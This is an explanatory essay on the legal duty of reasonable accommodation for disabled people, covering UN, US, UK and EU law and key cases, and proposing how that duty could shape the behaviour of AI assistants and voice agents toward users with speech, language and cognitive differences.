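# Reasonable accommodation as a norm for how AI assistants and agents behave

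## What reasonable accommodation is and which AI users it concerns

Reasonable accommodation is the legal duty to change a rule or practice that puts a disabled person at a disadvantage, unless the change would cost too much or alter what is being offered. In Britain the usual term is "reasonable adjustment". The duty developed in employment and now also applies to shops, banks, schools and public offices in many countries. It could also be a norm for AI assistants, which converse with people, and AI agents, which carry out tasks for them. Both deal daily with atypical users, whose speech, writing, cognition or way of interacting differs from what developers mostly trained or designed the systems for.

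In September 2025 the British charity STAMMA surveyed 356 people who stammer about their latest call to a business. One person's call went straight to a voice-activated menu, with no chance to mention the stammer, and the caller had to speak a 14-digit tracking number. The software could not recognise it, and after repeating it about ten times, growing more anxious and stammering more, the caller ended up in tears. STAMMA's press release *UK businesses failing in their duty to people who stammer* (2025) reports that 24% of respondents had got stuck in a voice recognition system and 14% had been hung up on. The charity collected these self-reports for a campaign about such calls, so they may overstate how common the problems are, but they are good evidence of what the problems are.

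That menu required every caller to say the number aloud without long gaps. This put the caller who stammers at a disadvantage, though presumably nobody intended that. The next legal question is whether some step would remove the disadvantage, such as letting the caller type the number or wait for a member of staff. STAMMA's *Taking Calls From People Who Stammer*, a guide for call centres, describes one such step at Cardiff's Principality Stadium, where callers can press 2 if talking isn't always easy for them. They get the same service as everyone else, from staff who know to leave more time. The company could refuse a step that imposed an undue burden or turned its phone line into a different service, but a "press 2" option seems unlikely to do either.

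### The definition

Article 2 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty, defines reasonable accommodation as changes that are needed and suitable, as long as they do not place a "disproportionate or undue burden" on whoever has to make them. They are required where a particular case needs them, so that disabled people can exercise all their rights on an equal basis with others. Under the same article, refusing a reasonable accommodation is a form of discrimination.

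The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the UN committee that supervises the treaty, explains in its *General comment (2018) on equality and non-discrimination* that an accommodation is reasonable if it achieves its purpose and suits the person. The word "reasonable" does not exempt organisations from the duty. Cost is considered only afterwards, under "undue burden", and an organisation that claims such a burden has to prove it. It can cite money, the effect on the enterprise, harm to other people, and health and safety. The resources of the whole organisation count, so a large company cannot rely on the small budget of one department.

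An employer can refuse an accommodation for reasons other than cost. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, counts as "undue hardship" any change that would fundamentally alter the nature or operation of a business. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), an employer does not have to remove an essential function from a job or lower a production standard that it applies to all staff, but it may still have to help a disabled worker meet that standard. In one of the agency's examples, a cashier who tires easily because of lupus asks for a stool. She can do the work as well sitting as standing, so the employer should provide one.

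### From religious observance to disability

The phrase entered US law through religion. In 1972 Congress amended the Civil Rights Act to require employers to accommodate a worker's religious observance, such as a Saturday sabbath, unless doing so caused undue hardship. Regulators applied the idea to disability under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers federal agencies and the organizations they fund. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) extended it to private employers and to businesses open to the public.

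Britain followed with the Disability Discrimination Act 1995. Section 6 dealt with employers. Part III required service providers to take reasonable steps to change any practice, policy or procedure that made a service "impossible or unreasonably difficult" for disabled people to use. The Equality Act 2010 replaced the 1995 Act in England, Wales and Scotland, but Northern Ireland kept the older law.

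### Who has to speak first

The employer and employee may not know at first which step will work, so under US law they discuss it in what is called the interactive process. Under the EEOC's guidance, an employee can start this process in plain English, without mentioning the ADA or the words "reasonable accommodation". Telling a supervisor that medical treatment makes it hard to arrive on time counts as a request, but only complaining that a chair is uncomfortable does not, because nothing links the complaint to a medical condition. The employee has to describe the problem but need not know the remedy. The employer may ask questions, and may ask for documents if the disability or the need is not obvious. An employer who never takes part in the discussion risks liability for failing to accommodate.

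A reactive duty, which begins with a request, does not help someone who has nobody to tell, as in the tracking-number call. The UN committee describes accommodation as a reactive duty owed to an individual, but partly addresses this problem by extending it to cases where an organisation should have realised that someone might need help. British employment law has a similar rule. According to the law firm Thompsons, an employer is exempt from the duty only if it neither knew of the disadvantage nor could reasonably have been expected to know.

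That exception can leave even people who disclose a disability or need unprotected. Employment Cases Update's *Glasson v The Insolvency Service* (2024) reports the case of an employee with a stammer who applied for promotion in 2020. He wrote on a form that he might need more time to finish his answers at interview. He came one point behind the second of two successful candidates, and complained that during the interview he had gone into "restrictive mode", cutting his answers short to avoid stammering. The Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed his appeal. An interviewer can know that a candidate stammers and still not notice that he is shortening his answers to avoid it, because they sound like any other short answers.

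British service providers have a heavier, anticipatory duty: they must prepare for disabled customers in general before any particular customer turns up. The Scottish guide *Reasonable Adjustments* says providers should not wait until a disabled person runs into difficulty. The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists applies this to phone menus in its *Position statement on automated telephone services* (2022). Keypad entry helps many people who stammer, but someone who operates a communication aid by eye gaze or a switch may not reach the key before the menu times out. The college therefore recommends a range of options, including longer response times, menus of at most two choices and an early route to a person.

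### Why the law permits more favourable treatment, and where it stops

Reasonable accommodation looks like special treatment to a sceptic, and the courts agree that it is. Laws against sex and race discrimination are broadly symmetrical, so an employer who favours women discriminates against men. Disability law is not symmetrical in this way. The leading British authority on this point is *Archibald v. Fife Council* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

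Mrs Archibald swept roads for the council until a rare complication of minor surgery in 1999 left her almost unable to walk. She could do desk work, retrained for it with the council's help, and applied for more than 100 council posts. All were on a slightly higher pay scale, and council policy required competitive interviews for any move to a higher grade. She got none of them, and in 2001 the council dismissed her. She argued that the council should have excused her from competing if she could show that she was suitable for a post. The employment tribunal rejected this as preferential treatment, which it thought the 1995 Act did not require.

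The Lords held that the tribunal had misread the Act. The tribunal had relied on a clause saying that nobody has to treat a disabled person more favourably, but that clause was expressly subject to the duty to make adjustments. Baroness Hale wrote that the Act does not regard the differences between disabled people and others as irrelevant, and that it "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". Lord Hope added that the aim of making adjustments is reached when the person is no longer at a substantial disadvantage. An organisation can therefore make many adjustments and still fall short. The Lords noted how much Fife Council had done for her and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether it should have gone one step further.

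American law draws the same contrast. According to the EEOC's commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Civil Rights Act bars employers from considering race or national origin at all, whereas the ADA requires them to consider whether an accommodation could remove a barrier. Most research on fair AI has dealt with race or gender. Binns and Kirkham (2021) argue in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that disability needs its own principles because equality law treats it differently. The tracking-number menu would pass a test that only checks whether a system treats everyone identically.

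More favourable treatment has limits, however, and one is its effect on other people. In the US Supreme Court case *US Airways, Inc. v. Barnett* (2002), Robert Barnett, a cargo handler, had moved to a lighter job in the mailroom after hurting his back. The job later came open to bids under the airline's seniority system, and at least two longer-serving colleagues planned to apply. Barnett asked for an exception so that he could stay, but the airline refused and he lost his job.

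The Court rejected both sides' main arguments by five votes to four, in an opinion by Justice Breyer reprinted in Open Casebook's *Disability Accommodation*. The airline argued that an accommodation can never override a neutral rule. Breyer replied that the duty would then achieve nothing, since a neutral furniture budget would be enough to deny a worker the chair she needs. Barnett argued that "reasonable" just means "effective", and that the employer must prove hardship separately. The Court rejected this reading of the ADA because a step can work perfectly for one employee and still be unreasonable in its effect on colleagues. The UN committee later read its own treaty in much the same way as Barnett had read the ADA. The Court held that seniority rules ordinarily prevail over a requested accommodation, because they give staff settled expectations of fair and uniform treatment. It had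 reached a similar result in a 1977 religious case, *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison*. An employee can still win by showing special circumstances, for example that the employer changes the seniority system so often, or already allows so many exceptions, that one more would hardly matter.

In *Reasonable Accommodation After Barnett*, the US National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, warned that lower courts could extend this reasoning to any accommodation that has some effect on other employees. That worry is fair, but the facts of the case suggest a narrower reading, because only one person could have the mailroom job. Giving one caller a longer pause on a phone line doesn't deprive the next caller of anything comparable.

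### Accommodation and accessibility

Accommodation differs from accessibility, which is the older and more familiar idea in software. Accessibility means building something so that disabled people can use it, whether or not any of them has tried to yet. Examples are a lift in a building and text labels that a blind user's software can read aloud. According to the UN committee, the duty to provide accessibility protects groups, applies before any individual needs it, and is unconditional, though states may fulfil it gradually. The duty to accommodate begins when a particular person needs it, and it must be met immediately unless doing so would impose an undue burden.

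Meeting an accessibility standard does not fulfil the duty to accommodate an individual. In a passage that the Carter Center excerpts, the committee wrote that accessibility standards can indicate what to provide but are not prescriptive, since accommodation aims at "individual justice" and takes account of a person's own choices. A chatbot might meet every published rule on contrast and keyboard control and still send six dense paragraphs to someone who can follow only two short sentences at a time. The British anticipatory duty falls between accessibility and accommodation, because it requires planning ahead for disabled people in general, as accessibility does, but only within the limits of what is reasonable, as with accommodation.

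### The users concerned

People who stutter, or stammer, repeat sounds, stretch them, or block, meaning that no sound comes out for some seconds. Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, as in Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. Aphasia, often the result of a stroke, is the loss of some ability to produce or understand language. It affects typing and reading as well as talking, and a person with aphasia may know exactly what they want but be unable to find the word. Other people speak through communication aids and compose each message slowly, sometimes letter by letter with their eyes, so their messages may come late and be very short.

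Dyslexia mainly affects reading and spelling. Autistic people often communicate more directly or literally than others expect, and many try to hide this, which is known as masking. People with ADHD may lose track of a long answer or jump between topics. People with an intellectual disability may need plain words and one step at a time. These are tendencies, and a diagnosis is a poor predictor of what a particular person needs on a given day. Stammering, for example, varies from person to person and from moment to moment, according to STAMMA's guide.

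Estimates of how many people have communication difficulties depend on what is counted. The RCSLT estimates that nearly 20% of people may have communication difficulties at some point in their lives. AbilityNet's *Expert Resources* gives a figure of 2.2 million people with communication problems, including those with autism, dementia or multiple sclerosis. STAMMA estimates that at least 550,000 adults in the UK stammer.

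Not all of them count as disabled in law. In Britain, a person counts as disabled if they have a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities. STAMMA's *Stammering Discrimination and the Law* (2023) advises that whether a stammer meets this test depends on how severe it is.

Two other groups, people writing in a second language and people with little schooling, fall outside disability law because they have no impairment. Second-language writers may have a claim under the law on race or national origin, but that law imposes no general duty to accommodate them. Many experiments on how AI models respond to unusual writing study these two groups, so the results apply to disabled users only by analogy. A model often cannot tell these writers from disabled users, since a misspelt question from someone with dyslexia may be identical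 to one from someone who left school at fourteen.

### Some technical terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and hold a conversation. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message, for example to keep its answers short. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. A speech recogniser is software that turns speech into text, and in many voice products the language model receives only that text. The recogniser also has to detect when a speaker has finished, which engineers call endpointing. It usually relies on the length of a pause, so it can easily mistake a block in mid-word for the end of a sentence.

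The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a caller says "I need to report a lost bank card" and the recogniser writes "I need to to report a last card". It has added a "to", turned "lost" into "last" and dropped "bank". That makes three errors in eight words, a WER of 37.5%.

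The error rate for stammered speech depends on whether the reference transcript includes repeated words. If the caller said "to" twice, a strict transcript has nine words and the recogniser made two mistakes, which gives 22%. If the transcript contains only the sentence the caller meant, it has eight words and the extra "to" counts as a third mistake, which gives 37.5%. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same recording.

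Results can also be useless despite a low WER. A recogniser that gets one digit in fourteen wrong has a WER of about 7%, but if its errors are independent, it will get a whole 14-digit tracking number right only about 35% of the time.

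## What the law already asks of companies that offer AI

An organisation stays responsible for a decision it hands to software. Binns and Kirkham apply this principle throughout their analysis of UK law, whether the software decides alone or only advises staff. They wrote in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so their main example is software that scores people rather than talks to them. Most of their reasoning also applies to assistants, but the part about services that consist of AI needs more care.

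### Why fairness methods made for race and sex fit disability badly

UK equality law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. Engineers can correct a biased model by using data on race or sex while building it, then withholding that data from the finished model. Alternatively, they can have the finished model use the characteristic to treat the groups differently. This tends to reduce accuracy less, but many developers avoid it for fear of committing direct discrimination.

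The law permits more favourable treatment of disabled people, as in *Archibald*, so that fear is misplaced for disability. Binns and Kirkham imagine an employer whose software scores video interviews and mistakes a speech impairment for a sign of a weak candidate. The law allows the employer to discount the software's score for applicants with speech impairments, and may even require it.

Disabled people also differ from one another too much for better training data to help them all. The accessibility researcher Shari Trewin, whom Binns and Kirkham quote, points out that balanced training data is hard to gather because disability has so many forms and degrees. Some lenders use models that have linked correct capitalisation in a loan application with creditworthiness. Such a model may give a lower score to a dyslexic applicant whose capitalisation has no bearing on whether they will repay.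 More data from dyslexic borrowers might correct that error, but an applicant whose difficulty is missing from the data would still need an individual adjustment.

In Britain an organisation cannot refuse an adjustment merely because it will probably not work, since the courts have held that a prospect of success can be enough. But the organisation chooses which adjustment to make. A bank could meet its duty by offering a good telephone line with human staff, even if the customer would rather it fixed the voice assistant.

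### Services must prepare, even for people they cannot identify

The anticipatory duty on shops and helplines makes sense because, unlike employers, they deal mostly with strangers, often only once. Most consumer assistants are services, or parts of one, so that duty covers them too. Binns and Kirkham conclude that a company would almost inevitably break the law somewhere by deploying an AI system without first investigating how it treats disabled people. Public authorities in Britain have an explicit duty to consider such effects.

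The Equality Act also prohibits "discrimination arising from disability", a rule that Binns and Kirkham describe as distinctive to the UK. A claimant has to show unfavourable treatment because of something that results from the disability, without having to find a non-disabled person who was treated better. The link need only be more than trivial, but the organisation can defend the treatment as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An assistant that ends a call because the caller took too long to answer might well fall under this rule. Unlike the anticipatory duty, though, the rule applies only if the organisation knew of the disability or was in a position to know, which is often not the case when the caller is anonymous.

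### When the AI is itself the service

In *Edwards v Flamingo Land*, a 2013 case about the limit on fundamental alteration, the court held that a restaurant did not have to start a takeaway service, even if a disabled customer had no other way to get its food. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service is inherently AI-based probably doesn't have to offer an alternative without AI. But an airline that only uses AI to help sell its flights must offer another way to book if that is a reasonable step for customers whom the AI puts at a substantial disadvantage.

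If this is right, companies that sell general-purpose chatbots have the strongest excuse, and businesses that put the same models on their helplines have the weakest. But the excuse only covers replacing the AI with something else, such as a person. A chatbot that answers in short sentences, or a voice assistant that waits four seconds instead of one, is still the same service. Nothing in the restaurant case would excuse a restaurant from reading its menu aloud to a blind customer. Binns and Kirkham were not considering adjustable assistants, and they qualify even the narrower claim with "likely" and "seemingly".

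### Knowing about the disability

An organisation often has to know about a disability to adjust for it, and data protection law limits how it may use that knowledge. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), originally an EU law that the UK also follows, information that reveals a disability is "special category" data, which an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use. Binns and Kirkham find several grounds that would let a company collect such data to test whether its system works for disabled people, so a company can't easily cite privacy as a reason for never testing.

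Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as rejecting a job applicant, and uses the disability as an input. The employer then needs either the applicant's explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, which it hardly is when the employer can reject the applicant. The public-interest ground on equal opportunity excludes decisions about particular individuals, and another promising ground covers only non-profit bodies that support disabled people. The employer may therefore discriminate if the software ignores a speech impairment, but break data protection law if it allows for one. Binns and Kirkham partly welcome this because it could keep badly repaired systems out of use. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rule on automated decisions but kept strict conditions for special category data, so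 the conflict remains.

Assistants mostly avoid this conflict, because waiting longer for an answer is not a decision with serious effects. But an assistant that stores a diagnosis, or guesses one from the way someone talks, is handling special category data. Trewin and colleagues suggested sending people who stutter or slur their words to a speech recogniser tuned for them, but warned that doing this based on a disability that AI had inferred would be an "ethical minefield".

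### Weak enforcement

A disabled person usually has to sue to enforce these duties. In an employment tribunal, each side normally pays its own costs. A customer who sues a service provider in the County Court also risks having to pay the company's costs, unless it is a small claim, and hardly anyone would take that risk over one failed phone call. Few claimants can get a lawyer, and Binns and Kirkham conclude that the law works in practice only for a persistent minority.

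Data protection law has been suggested as a cheaper route. A person can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, including data its software has derived, so a caller might obtain a speech recogniser's garbled transcript of their words. Charities and unions can also bring cases. A coalition of Dutch groups used data protection and human rights law to defeat SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. Companies must also assess the risks before processing personal data in new, high-risk ways, and must sometimes consult the people affected.

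### The American rules and an automated interview

*Modifications in policies, practices, or procedures* (eCFR), a current US regulation, requires a business open to the public to make reasonable changes to its practices when disabled customers need them. The business can refuse only if it shows that the change would fundamentally alter what it offers.

It is less clear which online businesses the ADA covers. In *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA* (Aboulafia, 2025), the law professor Blake Reid explained that Congress defined the businesses covered by listing kinds of places, such as restaurants and bowling alleys, months before the first website appeared. Courts have struggled ever since with services that have no physical location. A chatbot that exists only online is a harder case than a hotel's booking assistant, because hotels are on the list. Maitreya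 Shah of the American Association of People with Disabilities added that the federal web accessibility rules adopted in 2024 cover only the websites and apps of state and local governments.

The ADA applies more clearly to employers. They may not use selection criteria that screen out disabled applicants unless the job requires those criteria, and they must accommodate people during the application itself. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) applies both duties to an automated interview. The complaint was made for D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit since 2019 and had led a team of about 400 tax associates. When she applied for promotion in 2024, Intuit sent her to a recorded video interview run by a supplier, HireVue. She asked for captions typed by a person because parts of the interview had no subtitles. According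 to the complaint, Intuit did not provide them. She didn't get the job, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

The complaint also says that Intuit had earlier used software to check how closely staff followed their scripts on customer calls. The software processed D.K.'s deaf accent incorrectly and gave her low marks for departing from a script that she was following. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done to make the measurement more accurate and moved her from phone calls to text chat. The move raised her overall scores but took away work that customers had praised. If this account is accurate, Intuit changed D.K.'s job to suit the software and left the faulty measurement in place.

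Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) dates the filings, with state and federal agencies, to 19 March 2025. Intuit denies the allegations and says it accommodates all applicants, according to the American Society of Employers' *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*. The claims remain unproven. The claim about captions is the stronger one because it depends on what D.K. asked for and what Intuit provided. For the claim about scoring, the ACLU describes what HireVue's software can do and infers that it probably marked her down.

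### When an AI tool is the accommodation

Angeliz Bruno Cedeno, a security worker at Disney World in Florida, has light sensitivity and astigmatism. Her doctor prescribed Meta smart glasses, which contain a camera and an AI assistant, and she wore them at work until managers objected in June 2025. According to HRD's *Disney faces lawsuit over worker's prescription smart glasses accommodation*, she alleges that when she asked for an accommodation, Disney offered her a transfer or medical leave. She also alleges that a vice president confirmed that no policy prohibited the glasses, but that managers banned them eight days later. She sued on 23 October 2025.

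Maynard Nexsen's *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?*, a law firm's commentary, says *Cedeno v. Walt Disney World* is the first lawsuit over whether employers must allow AI tools as an accommodation, and that it is still in its early stages. The firm advises employers to treat a request for an AI tool like any other accommodation request. They should ask whether the tool lets the employee do the essential parts of the job, what it would cost, and whether they can reduce any risk to privacy or security. Many employers now forbid or restrict AI tools at work, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Barnett* suggests that a general ban is not enough to justify refusing a request, since the purpose of the duty to accommodate is to make exceptions to neutral rules.

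The case may still reveal little about AI. Ordinary prescription lenses correct astigmatism and tinted ones reduce glare, so the court could find that she had an effective alternative without a camera. A case brought by someone with aphasia who relied on a language model to find words would be a clearer test.

### Newer rules in Europe, California and Canada

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers a fixed list of products and services, including smartphones, consumer banking and online shopping. AI assistants are not on the list, so the directive covers a bank's chatbot only as part of the bank's service. It is unclear how far it covers a general-purpose chatbot beyond the page where customers buy a subscription. Its annex contains two requirements that are especially relevant to AI assistants, which apply to functions that its more detailed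 rules do not address. A service that requires vocal input must offer at least one way to use it without speaking, and there must be a simpler way to use it for people with limited cognition. A bank whose phone assistant accepted only speech would probably be in breach. The limits of undue burden and fundamental alteration apply here too, and very small service companies are exempt.

The EU's AI Act deals with disability mainly in two articles. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI that exploits a person's disability and distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An assistant could break this ban by manipulating a user with dementia into handing over savings, but not by merely interrupting them repeatedly. Article 16 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software but not everyday assistants, to meet EU accessibility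 requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council warns employers that software may discriminate against disabled job applicants if it measures reaction time or analyses tone of voice or facial expressions. The employer may then have to provide an accommodation. Canada's 2025 standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN/ASC-6.2, is broader but voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes it binding. Issued by the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada, it covers disabled people both as users of AI and as people about whom AI makes decisions, and it calls for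 their involvement in designing and governing the systems.

### How far the rules reach into a conversation

The US rule that comes closest to governing a conversation is about phone menus. Under section 36.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a business that answers calls with an interactive voice response system must make sure the system provides "effective real-time communication" with people who use aids such as text telephones. The eCFR's *Telecommunications* gives state and local governments the same duty. A voice agent built on a language model seems to be such a system. If the agent hung up on a caller who was still typing because it treated the silence as the end of the call, the business would probably have broken the rule. But the rule protects only people who use an aid, so someone who stammers and uses an ordinary phone has to rely on the general duty to change practices.

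Text chat has no equivalent rule. Accessibility guidelines cover how to build a page that works with a screen reader or a keyboard, but Cynthia Bennett, a researcher at Google, told Aboulafia that nobody can predict exactly what a generative system will put on that page. So a company can meet the guidelines for its chat window while its model produces answers that some users cannot understand.

British law might cover more through its concept of a "provision, criterion or practice". Binns and Kirkham show that courts read this phrase broadly enough to include unwritten workplace rules. A pause threshold, or a system prompt that makes a model reject misspelt requests, would very likely count. A tendency that nobody chose, such as talking down to users who mention a disability, is harder to classify. In indirect discrimination cases, at least, claimants can rely on statistics and need not explain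 why a practice disadvantages their group. A pattern across many conversations could therefore support a claim, but a single clumsy reply probably could not.

Courts have also not settled which company would be liable for the pattern. The business that offers the service is the obvious defendant, but it may have bought the model from a developer and have little control over it. The ACLU argues that HireVue is liable alongside Intuit, as an employment agency, as Intuit's agent and as an indirect employer. In Britain, a supplier that causes or induces a customer to discriminate can also be liable. Until courts settle this, a bank whose supplier offers no way to lengthen the pause may be able to make only one adjustment by itself, which is to transfer the caller to a member of staff.

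## How the legal duty could be turned into rules for a model

Legislators wrote the duty to accommodate for organisations, and courts usually apply it long after something has gone wrong. A model has to act while the person is still typing or talking. Any rules for a model are therefore derived from the duty and are not themselves law, and people who accept the duty could reasonably derive different ones.

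### From the legal test to a conversation

Under the British duty, a disabled person has to show that a practice puts them at a substantial disadvantage. Binns and Kirkham point out that the organisation must then find reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. With an AI assistant, the practice is usually a default that most users never notice. An engineer may have set a voice agent to treat 0.8 seconds of silence as the end of a turn, or training may have led a chatbot to answer in long, dense paragraphs.

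An employer's duty usually starts with a request. An assistant's duty would also start when a user states a need, such as "short sentences please" or "I stammer, give me time". As under US employment law, the user would not need any special words. The duty would also start after repeated failure, such as when the user says the same thing again, corrects the same word twice or types "too long". This matches the rule that an organisation should act when it could have realised that someone needed help.

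An agent can infer little from a single failure, because software mishears everyone sometimes. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on 5% of what most callers say, but on 40% of what one caller in fifty says. After one failure, the chance that the caller is in that smaller group is about 14%. After two in a row it is about 57%, if the failures are independent. That seems a sensible point to offer the keypad or a person. The agent does not need to know why it is failing, and if the caller was just unlucky, the offer takes only a few seconds of their time.

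The interactive process, which can take weeks in a workplace, becomes a narrow clarifying question. A good question is about the task or the adjustment, and the user can answer it with a word or a tap, such as "Fifteen or fifty?" or "Shorter answers?" "Could you rephrase that?" is a worse question because someone who is already struggling for words has to explain everything again. To answer "Do you have a condition I should know about?", the user would have to disclose more than the assistant needs to know.

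Undue burden will rarely justify refusing to change wording, because a short answer is no harder to produce than a long one. It matters more for a staffed helpline or a speech recogniser that engineers have to adapt to one person's voice. The limit on fundamental alteration is more important. In an assistant, it would protect accuracy, so a shorter answer about a medicine would still contain the warning. It would protect safety rules, so mentioning a disability would not get a user instructions for making a weapon. It would also protect other people, as the seniority system in *Barnett* protected longer-serving colleagues. An agent could ask a clinic for a longer appointment for a disabled patient, but it could not take a slot that someone else had already booked.

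Binns and Kirkham add that an organisation can comply with the duty by accident. If a voice agent waits four seconds for everyone only because nobody shortened the pause, it serves a caller who gets stuck on a word as well as an agent with a carefully written policy would. Compliance depends on whether the disadvantage is gone, so nobody has to settle whether a model understands disability.

### Who has to make each change

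Training a language model to be patient will not help a caller if the speech recogniser has already cut them off. Whoever controls a default therefore has to be responsible for changing it.

The developer decides how the model reads unusual text and which settings the deploying company can change. That company, such as a bank or a shop, chooses the pause limit, writes the system prompt and decides whether callers can reach a person. During the conversation, the model can notice that something is going wrong, ask about it and keep to the adjustment.

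Developers already divide responsibility along these lines. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, companies that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes two new chapters in the company's internal standard that separate the responsibilities of developers and deployers. But dividing responsibility can leave some work undone. A bank may assume that its supplier tested the recogniser on unclear speech, while the supplier assumes that the bank will lengthen the pause. Their contract could prevent this by stating who is responsible for each task.

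The deploying company can also block an accommodation, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose a retailer's system prompt requires customers to restate every order in a full sentence. Someone with aphasia might be unable to do so. Anthropic wants its Claude models to respect a company's "reasonable product decisions" without demanding a justification, and most instructions about tone and length are reasonable. A fair compromise would be for the model to follow these instructions by default but make exceptions on matters of form when a user states a need. If it cannot do that, it should at least tell the user how to reach a person.

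### Five candidate rules

The duty, translated in this way, supports five rules for the model and the software around it.

1. Do not treat unusual spelling, grammar, wording or pace as a sign of low ability or bad intent.
2. Let the user finish.
3. Honour a stated need without asking for proof, and keep to it until the user changes it.
4. Change the form of an answer before changing its substance.
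5. Do not guess a diagnosis.

Software that scores people by how they write or talk breaks the first rule, and an assistant can break it less visibly. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that text analysis would misjudge the emotions of autistic people, who may express emotion differently in writing. They also suggested that conversational agents may need to interpret atypical spelling or phrasing from users with dyslexia. An assistant that reads bluntness as hostility, or misspelling as ignorance, puts such users at a disadvantage.

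Letting the user finish mostly means setting how long the assistant waits when a speaker pauses, but it applies to text as well. Someone who uses a communication aid may send one question as four messages over three minutes, and an assistant that replies after the first message is interrupting them.

The third rule is more generous than US employment law, which sometimes lets an employer ask for documents. Employers have some reason to ask, because an accommodation may cost money or relieve someone of a task that a colleague then has to do. If a user falsely claims to be dyslexic to get short paragraphs, nobody loses anything. Asking for proof would make sense where the adjustment is valuable in itself, such as extra time in an exam that an AI system runs. The requirement to keep to a stated need resembles an instruction Anthropic has already given a model. In a system prompt quoted by Lawfare,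 it instructed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, always to leave out bullet points, headers and similar formatting once a person had asked for that. But stammering, fatigue and concentration vary from day to day, so the user needs an easy way to change the setting.

The form of an answer covers its length, order, vocabulary, speed and whether it comes as speech or text, while the substance covers the facts, warnings and choices on offer. The two overlap, since cutting an answer to two sentences always removes some substance. One test is whether the user would make the same decision after reading the adapted answer as after reading the original. For example, a short summary of a loan can leave out the lender's history but not the penalty for late payment.

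There are legal and practical reasons for the last rule. An inferred disability is sensitive data, and a diagnosis is a poor guide to what a person needs. The rule needs an exception for emergencies. For example, sudden trouble finding words can be a sign of a stroke, so if someone who was writing fluently ten minutes ago types "words gone arm heavy", the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance.

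### A question about a missed tablet

Suppose a man with aphasia types, "blood pressure tablet. morning forget. two now?" He may be asking whether to take two tablets to make up for the missed one. He may be saying that it is two o'clock and asking whether he can still take the missed tablet. Or he may have taken two already. Assume, for illustration, that these readings have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%.

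An assistant that gave only the standard advice, not to take a double dose to make up for a missed one, would answer the most likely question. But 15% of the time it would be warning a man against something he had just done, without telling him what to do next. A better reply would be: "Do not take 2 tablets together. Did you take 2 already? Yes or no?" The first sentence is safe whatever he meant, and his answer to the question shows whether the situation is urgent. If he answers yes, the assistant should tell him to phone a pharmacist or an urgent medical line now. If he answers no, it can ask for the name of the tablet or a photo of the box, because the right advice about a late dose depends on the medicine and when the next dose is due.

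A test of medical accuracy might miss the ways other replies would fail him. A full page on missed doses, with the right advice in the fourth paragraph, would be correct but useless to him. Asking him to rephrase the question in more detail would require him to do what he finds hardest. Refusing to discuss medicines with him because he "seems confused" would mean judging his ability to think by his grammar.

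The short reply leaves out how the drug works and keeps the instruction that matters. Guo and colleagues suggested that some people with aphasia may need pictures or icons. Those could help here, but he might also read a picture of two tablets with a cross through them as an instruction to take none.

### A payment that the agent may have misheard

A woman with dysarthria tells her bank's voice agent to pay a neighbour fifteen pounds. "Fifteen" sounds like "fifty", and the agent has to decide whether to check. It should ask when

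p × L > c

where p is the chance that it has misheard, L is the cost of acting on the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. The costs should be those that fall on the customer.

The following figures are assumptions. The agent mishears the amount in 1% of orders from most customers and in 20% of hers. Putting right a wrong payment takes time and trouble worth £10. Answering a check takes effort worth 20p for most customers and 80p for her, because speaking is slower and more tiring for her. For most customers the expected loss is 1% of £10, or 10p, which is less than 20p, so the agent should pay without checking. For her it is £2, which is more than 80p, so the agent should read the amount back and wait for a yes or no.

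That is the right decision for each payment, but the costs add up over 100 of them:

| Customer and method | Expected cost over 100 orders |
|---|---|
| Most customers, no check | 1 wrong payment at £10 = £10 |
| Speaker with dysarthria, no check | 20 wrong payments at £10 = £200 |
| Speaker with dysarthria, amount read back aloud | 125 checks at 80p = £100 |
| Speaker with dysarthria, amount chosen on a screen | 100 taps at 10p = £10 |

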